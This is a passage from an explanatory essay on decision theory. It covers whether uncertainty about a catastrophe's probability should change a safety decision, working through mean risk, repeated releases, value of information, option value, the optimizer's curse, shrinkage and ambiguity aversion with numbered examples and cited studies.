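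This is correct for a developer who already knows that the mean is 1%. Learning whether the product belongs to case A or case B would not change the developer's choice, and so could not improve it. But an analyst may have to work out the whole distribution to find the mean. In case B the most likely level of risk is zero, so a developer who asks only for that figure leaves the flaw out of the calculation.

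The argument of Cox and colleagues also requires that the action be final, which is a demanding condition. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a distribution over the rate of an event helps people weigh acting on the best estimate against waiting for more information. A developer who can postpone a release has the option to wait, so the argument does not cover that case.

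### The assumptions behind the proof

The proof covered only one release. Howard shows that the probability of r occurrences in n similar trials depends on the first n moments of the distribution (the averages of φ, φ², ..., φⁿ). With one trial, only the first moment, the mean, matters. With two, the average of φ² also matters, and it is larger for a wider distribution with the same mean. The chance of catastrophe in both of two releases is 1 in 10,000 in case A but 1 in 1,000 in case B, because a first catastrophe in B would reveal the flaw and raise the risk of the second release to 10%.

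The decision depends only on the mean under three assumptions. First, the loss L is the same under every hypothesis, which is why it could move outside the integral. This fails when probability and loss are linked. Second, the developer must choose at once, with no chance to inspect the product. Third, the developer has one coherent distribution p(φ). Someone who cannot say whether the flaw's probability is 1% or 40% has no single mean to use.

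The last assumption is that the developer maximises expected utility, which allows for a strong dislike of large losses. Suppose a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, who therefore counts it as 300 units of harm instead of 100. The break-even probability falls to 0.67%, and the measure becomes worth buying in both cases. This kind of risk aversion changes the threshold, but the developer still makes the same decision in A and B because expected utility, like expected loss, is linear in the probability.

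Some other ways of judging risk are not linear. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, examine expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes, which bank regulators use as the standard measure of market risk. In case A, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 1% in which catastrophe strikes and 4% without a loss, so the expected shortfall is 20 units. In case B, the expected shortfall is 100 units with the flaw, because catastrophe then fills the whole worst 5%, and zero without it. Their probability-weighted average is only 10 units.

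The less certain product now looks safer than the one whose risk is known. Van Oosten and Wang prove that averaging expected shortfalls across hypotheses always makes the uncertain product look safer or leaves the result unchanged. If the developer averages the probabilities before calculating the shortfall, B comes to 20 units, the same as A. The order of these two steps doesn't affect expected loss.

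### How width raises the mean

Analysts often start from a median and a range, and the width of the range then affects the decision by changing the mean. Siu and colleagues describe a reactor whose core-damage frequency has a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 5th percentile is 1 in a million per year and the 95th is 1 in 10,000. The most likely value is 1.4 in a million and the median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is 2.7 in 100,000, at the 76th percentile. They admit that the mean "has no everyday intuitive meaning" but still find it useful, partly because it reflects the whole distribution, whereas the median does not depend on how far the tails extend.

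A lognormal distribution makes the effect of width easy to calculate. Let R be the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th, and σ the standard deviation of the frequency's natural logarithm. Then:

σ = ln R / 3.29, and mean / median = e^(σ²/2)

| Ratio of 95th to 5th percentile | Mean divided by median | Percentile of the mean | Share of the mean from the top 5% of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
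| 100 | 2.7 | 76th | 40% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 85th | 68% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 92nd | 88% |

If the reactor's median stays at 1 in 100,000 while the range widens from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10,000, the mean rises to about 1 in 2,000. Once the range exceeds a factor of about 50,000, the mean is above the 95th percentile. The mean was also above the 95th percentile under the Beta(0.01, 1) prior after 1,000 clean trials.

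Overconfidence therefore affects the decision even when only the mean counts. Ake, of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warns that earthquake analysts who fail to capture the uncertainty in their inputs may get a biased mean. If the distribution is lognormal and the median is correct, too narrow a range always makes the mean too low. An analyst whose range spans a factor of 100 when the evidence supports a factor of 1,000 understates the mean more than threefold.

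### A mean that depends on the tail

The last column of the table gives a reason to distrust such means. At the widest range, 88% of the mean comes from the highest 5% of the distribution, where there is usually the least evidence.

Suppose an analyst reports only that a risk has a 5th percentile of 0.01%, a median of 0.1% and a 95th percentile of 1%. The mean could then be anywhere from about 0.1% to 5.5%, depending mostly on whether the top 5% of the distribution lies just above 1% or close to 100%. If the break-even probability is 2%, these percentiles don't determine whether to buy the measure. A lognormal curve through them has a mean of 0.27%, which would rule out buying it, but only because the analyst chose a formula that fixes the tail.

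The formula can also go badly wrong. If the median stays at 0.1% but the range widens to run from 0.001% to 10%, the lognormal mean rises to 5%, and the measure looks well worth buying. But the curve gives a 0.7% chance to probabilities above 100%, and those impossible values account for 63% of the mean. Resetting them to 100% lowers the mean to 2.5%, while discarding them lowers it to 1.9%, just below break-even, so the decision depends on which correction the analyst chooses.

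OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, which display results from a US earthquake hazard model, come with a warning that the average "can be dominated by outlier branches", where a branch is one combination of the model's assumptions. The maps show the ratio of the mean to the median at each place and the percentile at which the mean lies, so readers can see where a few extreme assumptions may be producing most of the estimated hazard. Anyone reporting a mean risk of catastrophe could report the same two figures.

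Adding a second level of probability doesn't make an estimate more robust either. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) notes that a small error in a higher-order probability can change a decision, just as an error in an ordinary one can. In case B, raising the flaw's probability from 10% to 21% takes the mean above break-even, and few developers could justify choosing one of those figures over the other.

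A percentile leaves out whatever lies beyond it, including the flaw itself if the flaw is unlikely enough, which is why it depends less on the far tail than the mean does. If the mean depends heavily on the far tail, that is a reason to examine the tail and test the decision against other plausible tails, rather than to switch to a percentile.

### Can one number hold all that one knows?

Many people object to the mean because it hides how much they know. *the ap distribution*, a LessWrong forum post about an idea from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, compares a fair coin with one that always lands on the same, unknown side. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for either coin, but seeing one toss would change the estimate only for the second. Jaynes proposed keeping the whole distribution over possible probabilities, which some writers call a meta-probability.

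Commenters on the post replied that statisticians already do this under another name when they put a distribution over an unknown parameter. One defended Jaynes's version as a compact way to store evidence, because the mean gives the probability of the event and the shape shows how easily new evidence would change that probability. Nobody in the exchange disputed that the same bet is right for the next toss of either coin.

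Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, argues that an ordinary probability model already contains the information about how far an estimate could move. He imagines a coin from a dishonest gambler's basement, with an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. If he had to bet on the next toss, he would still bet as though the coin were fair.

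A gambling puzzle seems to show that more than the mean matters. Two slot machines each take a dollar and return two dollars when they pay out. The first pays out 45% of the time. The second is equally likely to be one that pays out 90% of the time or one that never does. A player with a single dollar should keep it, because the expected return is 90 cents on either machine. A player with a hundred dollars should avoid the first machine but try the second, since one payout would prove that it pays out 90% of the time.

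The first coin has the same probability of winning on both machines, so that probability alone cannot explain the difference. But the second player is choosing a strategy for a hundred coins, and its value depends on the probabilities of whole sequences. The probability of two payouts in a row is about 20% on the first machine and 40% on the second. A Bayesian who keeps the full distribution can calculate all of these as ordinary probabilities. The player with one dollar needs only the 45% chance of winning a single play.

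The objection is therefore right about what people should remember and report, but it does not show that a single, final choice should depend on more than the mean. Alexander, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, would answer "no" both to whether vaccines cause autism and to whether drinking monkey blood does, although dozens of studies support the first answer and none support the second. He is content to let people ask separately how much evidence supports each answer.

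Whether to seek more information before acting depends on what the decision-maker can still do. Pearl borrows an example from Spiegelhalter in which a patient arrives at a specialist clinic with a 10% chance of stomach cancer, based only on how common the disease is there. The doctor may be unwilling to act on that figure before asking questions, but quite willing to order an endoscopy if the chance is still 10% afterwards. Pearl adds a patient who refuses to answer. The refusal makes the doctor no surer of the 10%, but it removes the reason to wait, so the doctor has to decide about the endoscopy using that figure.

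## When does the width change a decision made by expected value?

A developer who must decide at once about a single release needs only the mean risk. Most developers make many releases, can inspect a product before release, and can sometimes withdraw it. Each of these can make the width of the interval matter even to someone who cares only about expected loss, and a wider interval sometimes justifies less caution. In case A, as before, the developer knows that the risk per release is 1%. In case B, there is a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. The risk per release is 10% if the flaw exists and zero if it doesn't.

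### Many releases with the same unknown risk

If the risk per release is φ, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is 1 − (1 − φ)^n. For ten releases, this is 9.6% in case A. In case B it is 65% with the flaw and zero without it, which averages 6.5% when weighted by the probability of the flaw.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of catastrophes in 10 releases | 0.1 | 0.1 |
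| Chance of at least one in 10 releases | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| Chance of two or more in 10 releases | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Chance of at least one in 100 releases | 63% | 10% |

If each catastrophe causes a loss of 100 units and the losses add up, the expected loss over ten releases is 10 units in both cases, and the width still has no effect. If the catastrophe is terminal, it can happen only once, and the expected loss is 9.6 units in A and 6.5 in B. A permanent safeguard that costs 8 units is then worth buying only in A. The product in B, whose risk is less certain, needs less protection because there is a 90% chance that it has no flaw and is safe however often the developer releases it.

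The width has the opposite effect when catastrophes are survivable but a second one does much more harm than the first. If two or more catastrophes would cost the developer an extra 1,000 units, the expected loss over ten releases is about 14 units in A and 36 in B, so a safeguard costing 20 units is worth buying only in B.

Both results are examples of Jensen's inequality, a rule about averages on curved graphs. If a graph bends downwards, so that each step to the right adds less height than the last, the average height of two points on it is lower than the graph's height midway between them. If it bends upwards, the average is higher. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten releases bends downwards as φ rises, because it can't exceed 100%. Raising φ from 1% to 10% multiplies that chance by less than seven. The chance of two or more bends upwards until φ reaches about 11%, and the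 same rise in φ multiplies it by 62. Mosleh and Bier (1996) state in *Uncertainty about Probability: A Reconciliation with the Subjectivist Viewpoint* that, in general, uncertainty about a probability can matter to a decision whenever the expected result is nonlinear in that probability.

The effect can be large. In *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities*, Myers (1993) simulated a program that applies rules 100 times and scores +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. One set of rules succeeds half the time. The other is equally likely to have a success rate of 75% or 25%. Both have an expected score of zero, but scores from the first set cluster around zero, while those from the second cluster around +50 and −50. If a final score of −40 or below is a disaster, the first set leads to disaster in about 1 run in 25,000 and the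 second in 45% of runs. A program that needed +40 to survive should choose the second set, which is far more likely to reach that score. Myers concluded that agents in a strong position will tend to be conservative and those in a weak position will tend to choose highly uncertain actions.

All of this requires the trials to share the same unknown probability. Myers compares drawing every ball from one urn, chosen at random at the start, with drawing each ball from a newly chosen urn. If every release had its own independent 10% chance of a new flaw, the risk would be 1% each time regardless of what had happened before, and ten releases in B would be as dangerous as ten in A. Real products usually fall between these two cases, because a new version keeps much of the old one's design.

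The calculation for two or more catastrophes also assumes that the developer keeps releasing after the first. That would be foolish in B, because the first catastrophe proves that the flaw exists and raises the risk of the next release to 10%. Howard found the same effect in a numerical example for nuclear power, where the failure of one plant in a group considerably raised the probability of a second failure. A clean release in B lowers the probability of the flaw to 9.1% and the mean risk to 0.91%. Neither event changes the estimate in A, so the developer can use earlier outcomes to improve later decisions only in B.

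### What a test is worth

Now suppose there is only one release, but an inspection can first reveal whether the product has the flaw. The safety measure costs 2 units and removes the risk. Without the inspection, the developer in B declines the measure and has an expected loss of 1 unit. With the inspection, the developer buys the measure only if the flaw exists, which costs 2 units 10% of the time, or 0.2 units on average. The value of information is therefore 0.8 units, and any inspection costing less than that is worthwhile. In A there is nothing to find, so the inspection has no value.

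The calculation works for other flaws too. If the flaw has probability q and the mean risk stays at 1%, a flawed product has an expected loss of 1/q units. The inspection then saves 1/q − 2 units with probability q:

value of a perfect test = q × (1/q − 2) = 1 − 2q

A rarer and deadlier flaw makes the interval wider and the test more valuable. If q is 1% and the flaw makes catastrophe certain, the test is worth 0.98 units. If q is 50%, a flawed product has a risk of 2%, the break-even probability, so the test is worth nothing. Even a wide interval therefore makes information valuable only if the interval extends past the break-even probability, because otherwise nothing the developer could learn would change the decision.

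In *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) report a general version of this result. When payoffs are linear in the unknown quantity, spreading out the prior around the same mean never lowers the value of information. They also give a counterexample with nonlinear payoffs, where one option pays off only if the unknown quantity is close to zero. Once the uncertainty is wide enough, that option has such a low expected payoff that the decision-maker would reject it without more information, and further widening makes information less valuable.

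Even a perfect test of the product is less useful than knowing whether the release will cause a catastrophe. A developer who knew that would buy the measure only in the 1% of cases where a catastrophe would occur. That knowledge is worth 0.98 units in both A and B. Howard proved that knowing whether an event will happen is always worth at least as much as knowing its true probability. But an inspection can only reduce ignorance about the product, and in A the remaining uncertainty is all chance.

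Most tests also give some wrong results. Suppose the inspection raises the alarm for a share s of flawed products and a share f of sound ones, and the developer buys the measure after an alarm. Each correct alarm saves 8 units and each false one wastes 2, so the test is worth 0.1 × s × 8 − 0.9 × f × 2, or 0.8s − 1.8f. If s is 50% and f is 10%, the test is worth 0.22 units. If flawed products set off the alarm only twice as often as sound ones, an alarm would raise the probability of the flaw to 18% and the mean risk to 1.8%. That is still below break-even, so the developer would ignore the alarm and the test would be worthless.

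People who overstate what they know will undervalue such tests. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite experiments in which 20% to 45% of true values fell outside ranges that people were 98% sure contained them. They also examined nearly 400 forecasts of American energy demand in 1990. In the distribution that best fit the errors, almost half of outcomes are more than two stated standard deviations from the forecast, compared with 5% for a bell curve. A developer who wrongly believes that even a flawed product has a risk of at most 1.5% will see no reason to inspect it, because 1.5% is below the break-even risk.

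### When waiting pays

If waiting a month for the inspection result costs 0.5 units in lost sales, the developer should wait in B and release at once in A. The mean risk is the same in both cases, so the decisions differ only because of what the developer could learn from the inspection.

American officials faced this choice twice within a few years, as Friedman and Zeckhauser recount. In 2007 the CIA was virtually certain that a building at al-Kibar in Syria was a military reactor. President Bush chose not to strike, partly because the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, so there was little harm in studying it further. In autumn 2010 President Obama heard that Osama bin Laden might be living in Abbottabad, and asked for more intelligence. By the following spring the agencies had run out of useful ways to collect it, and every week increased the danger that the occupants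 would notice they were being watched. Obama ordered the raid, although the evidence was weaker and the analysts more divided than they had been over the reactor. The agencies could expect to learn much less by waiting than they could in the autumn.

A staged release is a way to learn by using the product on a small scale. Suppose a trial with few users has a probability d of exposing the flaw, if it exists, through an accident that costs ℓ units. The trial also delays the full release, at a cost of k units. Exposing the flaw saves 8 units, because the developer then buys the measure for 2 units instead of facing an expected loss of 10. The trial is worthwhile if

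0.1 × d × (8 − ℓ) > k

If d is 50% and the small accident causes a loss of 2 units, the left side is 0.3, so the trial is worthwhile when the loss from delay is less than 0.3 units. More releases after the trial would justify a longer delay, since each release could use what the trial taught.

The formula also gives the two conditions under which a staged release fails. If even the first failure is fatal, ℓ is 100 and the left side is negative. The developer would learn of the flaw only by suffering the loss they wanted to avoid. If the flaw stays dormant until the product has many users, d is zero, and the trial takes time without revealing anything. A clean trial is then dangerous if the developer mistakes it for evidence of safety. For either kind of risk, a wide interval is not a reason to release the product gradually and watch. It may still be a reason to inspect the design, or to test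 the product under conditions that would trigger the flaw where it can do little harm.

A developer can also learn about the risk from ordinary use. Suppose the developer in B plans ten releases, would survive any catastrophe, and will buy the measure for all later releases as soon as one occurs. The expected loss is 7.2 units, compared with 10 for a developer who never buys it. Because the developer can correct mistakes, the uncertain product is more attractive than one with a known risk of 1%, where a catastrophe would reveal nothing new about the risk. But an inspection before the first release would lower B's expected loss to 2 units, so it is still worth paying up to 5.2 units for one.

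### Choices that cannot be undone

Some releases, such as software that anyone can copy, are permanent. Suppose no safety measure exists, the product brings a benefit of 1.5 units in each of two years, and each year of use carries the risk of one release. The expected loss is 1 unit a year, so a permanent release has an expected gain of 0.5 units a year, or 1 unit in total. Research will show by the end of the first year whether the flaw exists.

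In A, the developer should release the product now, because waiting would only forgo the first year's gain. In B, a developer who waits will release the product in the second year if it has no flaw, which gives an expected gain of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 units. Waiting is therefore better in B, even though an immediate release has a positive expected gain. If the developer could withdraw the product after the first year, an immediate release would be the best choice in B, with an expected gain of 0.5 + 1.35 = 1.85 units. The ability to withdraw therefore adds 0.5 units to the best expected gain in B and nothing in A.

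Two economics papers from 1974 established this idea, which economists call option value. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. They showed that someone who expects to learn more should count the lost chance to use that knowledge against developing now. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Henry showed that people who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose irreversible options too often. Both arguments apply even to decision-makers who are neutral towards risk.

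Option value can also count against a safety measure. Suppose the flaw in B has a probability of 30%, which makes the mean risk 3% and the expected loss over ten releases 30 units. A permanent redesign would remove the risk for 15 units, and the developer could never recover the money. The redesign looks like a bargain. But if an inspection will reveal the flaw after the first release, the developer can do better by waiting:

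| Strategy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Redesign now | 15 units |
| Release once unprotected, then redesign if the flaw exists | 3 + 0.3 × 15 = 7.5 units |
| Buy the 2-unit measure for the first release, then redesign if the flaw exists | 2 + 0.3 × 15 = 6.5 units |

The best strategy is temporary protection while the developer investigates. Unlike the third strategy, the second assumes that the first release can't do irreparable harm. When both the harm and the losses from preventing it are irreversible, option value is a reason both for prevention and for holding off, and calling the risk irreversible doesn't show which reason is stronger. The choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do and how soon the evidence will arrive. Temporary measures avoid much of this conflict, provided that they work and somebody investigates in the meantime.

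### The optimizer's curse

So far the developer has known the correct mean, but in practice they have only estimates, and they often choose between several options by comparing them. Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) showed that the option with the best estimate will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on an effective altruism wiki, quotes the paper's simplest example. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option will on average be worth 0.85 less than its estimate. Bidders for a contract have the same problem, because the lowest bid often comes from the firm that most underestimated the cost. Similarly, a developer who picks the safest-looking of several designs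 will tend to underestimate its risk.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that disappointment with the chosen option doesn't necessarily mean the choice was bad. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even though expectations for it are too high. In 2007, Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated figures and confirmed that the disappointment shrinks when the options' true values are further apart.

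Picking the highest estimate leads to bad choices when some estimates are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator comparing 30 programmes whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved. The estimates had an error of 50 lives for half the programmes, called "grounded", and 200 lives for the other half, called "speculative". The speculative programmes were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it usually wasn't the best programme. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate from all 30.

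The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what one would have expected without it. If μ is the prior mean, V the estimate, and σ the standard deviation of the true values or of the errors, then:

corrected estimate = αV + (1 − α)μ, where α = 1 / (1 + (σ_error / σ_true)²)

In the simulation, α is 0.8 for the grounded programmes and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative programme needs an estimate four times as high to match a grounded one. With this correction, the evaluator chose a grounded programme 90% of the time and chose the right kind of programme 75% of the time. titotal admits that real evaluators rarely know either standard deviation, and that errors shared by all the options weaken the curse, so a correction that ignores shared errors will be too large.

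### A noisy estimate is not yet a mean

Shrinkage is needed even when there is only one option to assess. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second. He points to a beer-rating site that adds ten imaginary reviews at the average of 3.66 stars to each beer's real ones. That formula would give the first restaurant 3.97 stars and the second 4.70.

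Dario Amodei, later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worked out the correction for Karnofsky for the case of bell-shaped errors. The corrected mean is the average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, which is the same rule that titotal used. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 is corrected to 5 when its error also has a standard deviation of 1, and to about 0.1 when its error has a standard deviation of 10.

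Karnofsky used this against "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. If the claimed value is X and its error is also about X, the corrected value is X / (X² + 1), which falls as the claim grows once X exceeds 1. He thought it was a mistake to take the estimate at face value and allow a 99.99% chance that it is worthless, because a large enough claim would still outweigh everything else after that discount.

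This conclusion depends on the thin tails of the bell curve. A prior with a standard deviation of 1 gives a value above 10 a probability of less than 1 in 10²², so it rules out extravagant claims before anyone has looked at the evidence. Toby Ord, a co-author of *Probing the Improbable*, replied beneath the post that neither a bell curve nor its logarithmic version is the right prior for such cases. He also objected that the post confused the aim of maximising expected value with a poor way of calculating it. Amodei answered that the objection was practical but still very general, and that expected value may be the right goal even though explicit calculations of it are often too hard to get right. Ord's distinction seems correct, because a raw estimate with a large error isn't the mean of a posterior distribution, so the rule that only the mean matters doesn't apply to it.

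Shrinkage can raise or lower a risk estimate. Suppose hazards of a certain kind have a median risk of 1 in 100,000, and their risks form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Two analysts each study a different one of these hazards. One reports a risk of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100 million. The table shows how the posterior mean for each hazard depends on the usual size of the analysts' errors.

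| Analyst's estimate | Mean if errors are typically a factor of 10 | Mean if errors are typically a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 840 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 840,000 | 1 in 48,000 |

Correcting for noise lowers the first analyst's high estimate and raises the second analyst's low one. A safety measure that breaks even at a risk of 0.5% looks worth buying on the first analyst's raw figure but not on either corrected one. The second analyst's figure rises more than a hundredfold even with the smaller errors. A wider distribution with the same median still has a higher mean here, and the corrected figures include that effect. But noise also moves the median towards the prior, and for the first analyst this lowers the mean by more than the extra width raises it.

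The correction needs a prior, and for an unprecedented catastrophe it is hard to say which other hazards to base it on. If an expert says 1% after considering how rarely such disasters happen, the estimate already includes the correction, and a reader who shrinks it again will underestimate the risk. A developer should therefore ask how an estimate was made as well as how wide its interval is.

GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* goes further, arguing that a shakier estimate deserves less weight even after the Bayesian adjustment. Expected value doesn't justify this second discount when the choice is final, because the adjusted mean already accounts for the shakiness.

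### How officials use stated confidence

Intelligence agencies attach labels such as "low confidence" to their judgements, but seldom explain what a reader should do with them. Friedman and Zeckhauser separate three meanings of confidence: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much the estimate could change with more study. In their experiment, national security professionals considered a hostage-rescue scenario in which analysts gave either a 60% or a 75% chance that the hostages were in a certain compound. The researchers also varied each of the three kinds of confidence at random.

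Under expected value, the third kind should matter most when deciding whether to wait. It affected whether participants wanted to gather more information twice as much as it affected any other answer they gave. But disagreement between analysts also mattered, in a way the researchers hadn't predicted. The table shows average support for gathering more information on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Analysts largely agree | Analysts disagree |
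|---|---|---|
| More study could change the assessment | 5.19 | 5.32 |
| More study is unlikely to change it | 4.31 | 5.01 |

Disagreement among analysts raised support for waiting by 0.7 points when more study was unlikely to help, but made no detectable difference when more study could help. Friedman and Zeckhauser regard this as a sensible two-step rule, in which officials first ask whether they can learn more and then whether the analysts agree.

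The second step is harder to justify by expected value, since waiting has no benefit if nothing will change. One defence is that disagreement can be investigated. When Obama asked why two of his advisers put the probability of bin Laden's presence at 95% and 60%, Michael Morell, who had given the lower figure, explained that the counterterrorism team trusted its methods after recent successes. He had become wary of circumstantial evidence after the mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In a short conversation, the president learned some of the reasons behind both estimates.

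Participants may also have doubted the analysts' claim that more study wouldn't help, and that doubt would be reasonable. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 probability estimates by nearly 2,000 national security officials from over forty countries. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain throughout. These were quick answers to survey questions, mostly about current facts, so they don't show how far off a careful estimate of a rare catastrophe would be. In the study, two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

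If participants believed that nothing more could be learned, the value of information cannot explain their reluctance to act. The reluctance may have come from ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones with the same mean.

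## Is it rational to prefer a known risk to an unknown one with the same mean?

Many people prefer a known risk to an unknown one even when the choice is final and there is nothing more to learn. Under expected utility theory this is a mistake, because the two risks have the same mean. Some decision theorists think the theory is wrong about this, and they have built models in which the width of the interval matters in its own right.

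### Ellsberg's urns

The best-known evidence comes from a thought experiment that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, describes it with two urns that contain only black and white balls. You have counted the balls in one urn, and exactly half are black. You know nothing about the mix in the other. Which urn would you choose if you won a prize for drawing a black ball, and which would you choose if the prize were for a white ball?

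People tend to choose the known urn whether they are betting on black or on white. Someone who does this must think that black is more likely in the known urn than in the unknown one, and that white is too. Both beliefs can't be true, because the probabilities of black and white add up to 1 in each urn, so no single probability function fits the two choices.

The known urn resembles case A, where the risk per release is 1%, and the unknown urn resembles case B, where there is a 10% chance of a flaw that makes the risk 10%. But people do not always avoid the unknown risk. Hill notes that with ten possible colours instead of two, they tend to bet on the unknown urn. In some experiments with losses instead of prizes, most people also preferred the unknown risk. A catastrophe is an unlikely loss, so the two-colour urns are a poor guide to how people feel about catastrophic risk. A survey of preferences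 also would not show what a developer ought to do.

### The smooth ambiguity model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a formula that allows for the preference. It takes an average twice:

V(f) = ∫ g( ∫ u(f) dπ ) dμ

f is an option, u measures the utility of its outcomes, and π is one hypothesis about how likely those outcomes are. The inner integral is the option's expected utility if π is true. The function g transforms each expected utility, and the outer integral averages the results over the hypotheses, using the second-order distribution μ. If g is a straight line, the formula ranks options as expected utility does. The model represents ambiguity aversion with a g that bends downwards, which makes the decision-maker dislike options whose expected utility varies a lot between hypotheses.

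Klibanoff and colleagues imagine someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed. This person is less sure of that figure than of a 20% chance in a lottery, and wants to act more cautiously on it.

A convenient choice for g is an exponential curve. An uncertain product is then as bad as a sure loss of

(1/a) × ln( Σ μᵢ e^(a × ELᵢ) )

where ELᵢ is the expected loss under hypothesis i, μᵢ is the probability of that hypothesis, and a is the degree of ambiguity aversion per unit of loss. In case B, the expected loss is 10 units with the flaw and zero without it. For a = 0.1, the formula gives ln(0.1 × e + 0.9) / 0.1, or about 1.6 units. For a = 0.2, it gives about 2.5. The safety measure costs 2 units, so only the second developer buys it. In case A there is just one hypothesis, with an expected loss of 1 unit. The formula then gives 1 unit for any value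 of a, and neither developer buys the measure.

The value of a is a matter of taste, so evidence about the product cannot determine it. Suppose a developer thinks the expected loss is equally likely to be zero or 10 units, for an average of 5. A developer with a = 0.1 would treat this as equivalent to a sure loss of 6.2 units, and one with a = 0.2 as equivalent to a sure loss of 7.2.

Ambiguity aversion differs from risk aversion, which is a dislike of large losses however well their probability is known. The risk-averse developer who feared bankruptcy would buy the measure in both A and B, while an ambiguity-averse developer may buy it only in B.

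Width can have a very large effect. Each product in the table has a mean risk of 1% and an expected loss of 1 unit.

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Equivalent sure loss, a = 0.1 | Equivalent sure loss, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw possible, known risk of 1% | – | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2% | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| 1% | 100% | 54 | 77 |

A difficulty with the last row is that its values depend on how the risk is described. In case A, an engineer could say that 1% of releases contain a hidden combination of circumstances that will cause a catastrophe, and that the rest do not. The 1% is then a probability over hypotheses, and the equivalent loss rises from 1 unit to 54, although the product has not changed.

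Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, offer a way to choose the hypotheses. They study a version of the model in which the decision-maker believes data could reveal the true probabilities. A long series of releases in case A would show catastrophes 1% of the time, so 1% is the true probability and there is no ambiguity. In case B the series would show either 10% or zero. This works for hazards that repeat, but there is no such series for a catastrophe that can happen only once, so the answer depends on how the analyst chooses to describe the hazard.

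### How much protection to buy

Many safety decisions involve choosing how much to spend, as well as whether to spend. Suppose the developer can remove any share x of the risk at a cost of 2x² units. Removing all of it still costs 2 units, but each additional percentage point costs more than the one before. In A, all three developers remove 25% of the risk. In B, the developer who goes by the mean still removes 25%, but the one with a = 0.1 removes 42% and the one with a = 0.2 removes 54%.

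Economists have done the same kind of calculation for climate policy, where models disagree about how much warming and damage to expect. Millner, Dietz and Heal (2013), in *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, put the smooth model into DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy. They found that cutting emissions becomes more valuable as ambiguity aversion rises, and that the increase is very large in some plausible cases. Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni (2017), in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks Under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, used experts' estimates of climate catastrophes and also concluded that the uncertainty justifies deeper cuts. They found that the optimal cut depends mainly on how disagreement between the models changes as emissions fall.

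The result in case B has the same explanation. Without protection, the two hypotheses differ by 10 units of expected loss. Removing half the risk reduces the difference to 5, which is an extra benefit for someone who dislikes the difference itself. If protection increased the difference instead, ambiguity aversion would be a reason to buy less protection.

### When the measure is the unknown part

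Suppose a product has a known risk of 3%, so its expected loss is 3 units. A new safety patch costs 2 units and will probably remove the risk, but there is a 10% chance that it contains a fault and raises the risk to 8%. With the patch, the average total cost is 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.8 units, so a developer who decides by the mean installs it. The ambiguity-averse developers treat the patched product as equivalent to a sure loss of 3.2 units (a = 0.1) or 3.7 (a = 0.2), so both refuse the patch. Ambiguity aversion favoured the safety measure in case B but leads developers to reject it here, because the measure is now the source of the ambiguity.

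Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, finds the same split in a choice between three kinds of charitable programme. The first, such as handing out malaria nets, almost certainly does a small amount of good. The second, which she calls existential insurance, slightly lowers the chance of a disaster such as nuclear war. The third, the existential lottery, slightly raises the chance of something wonderful, such as settling other planets. In her example, the disaster has a utility of −100, the wonderful event +100 and ordinary life zero. Each programme adds 1 unit of expected utility, and the insurance and the lottery each do this by changing a probability by 1 percentage point.

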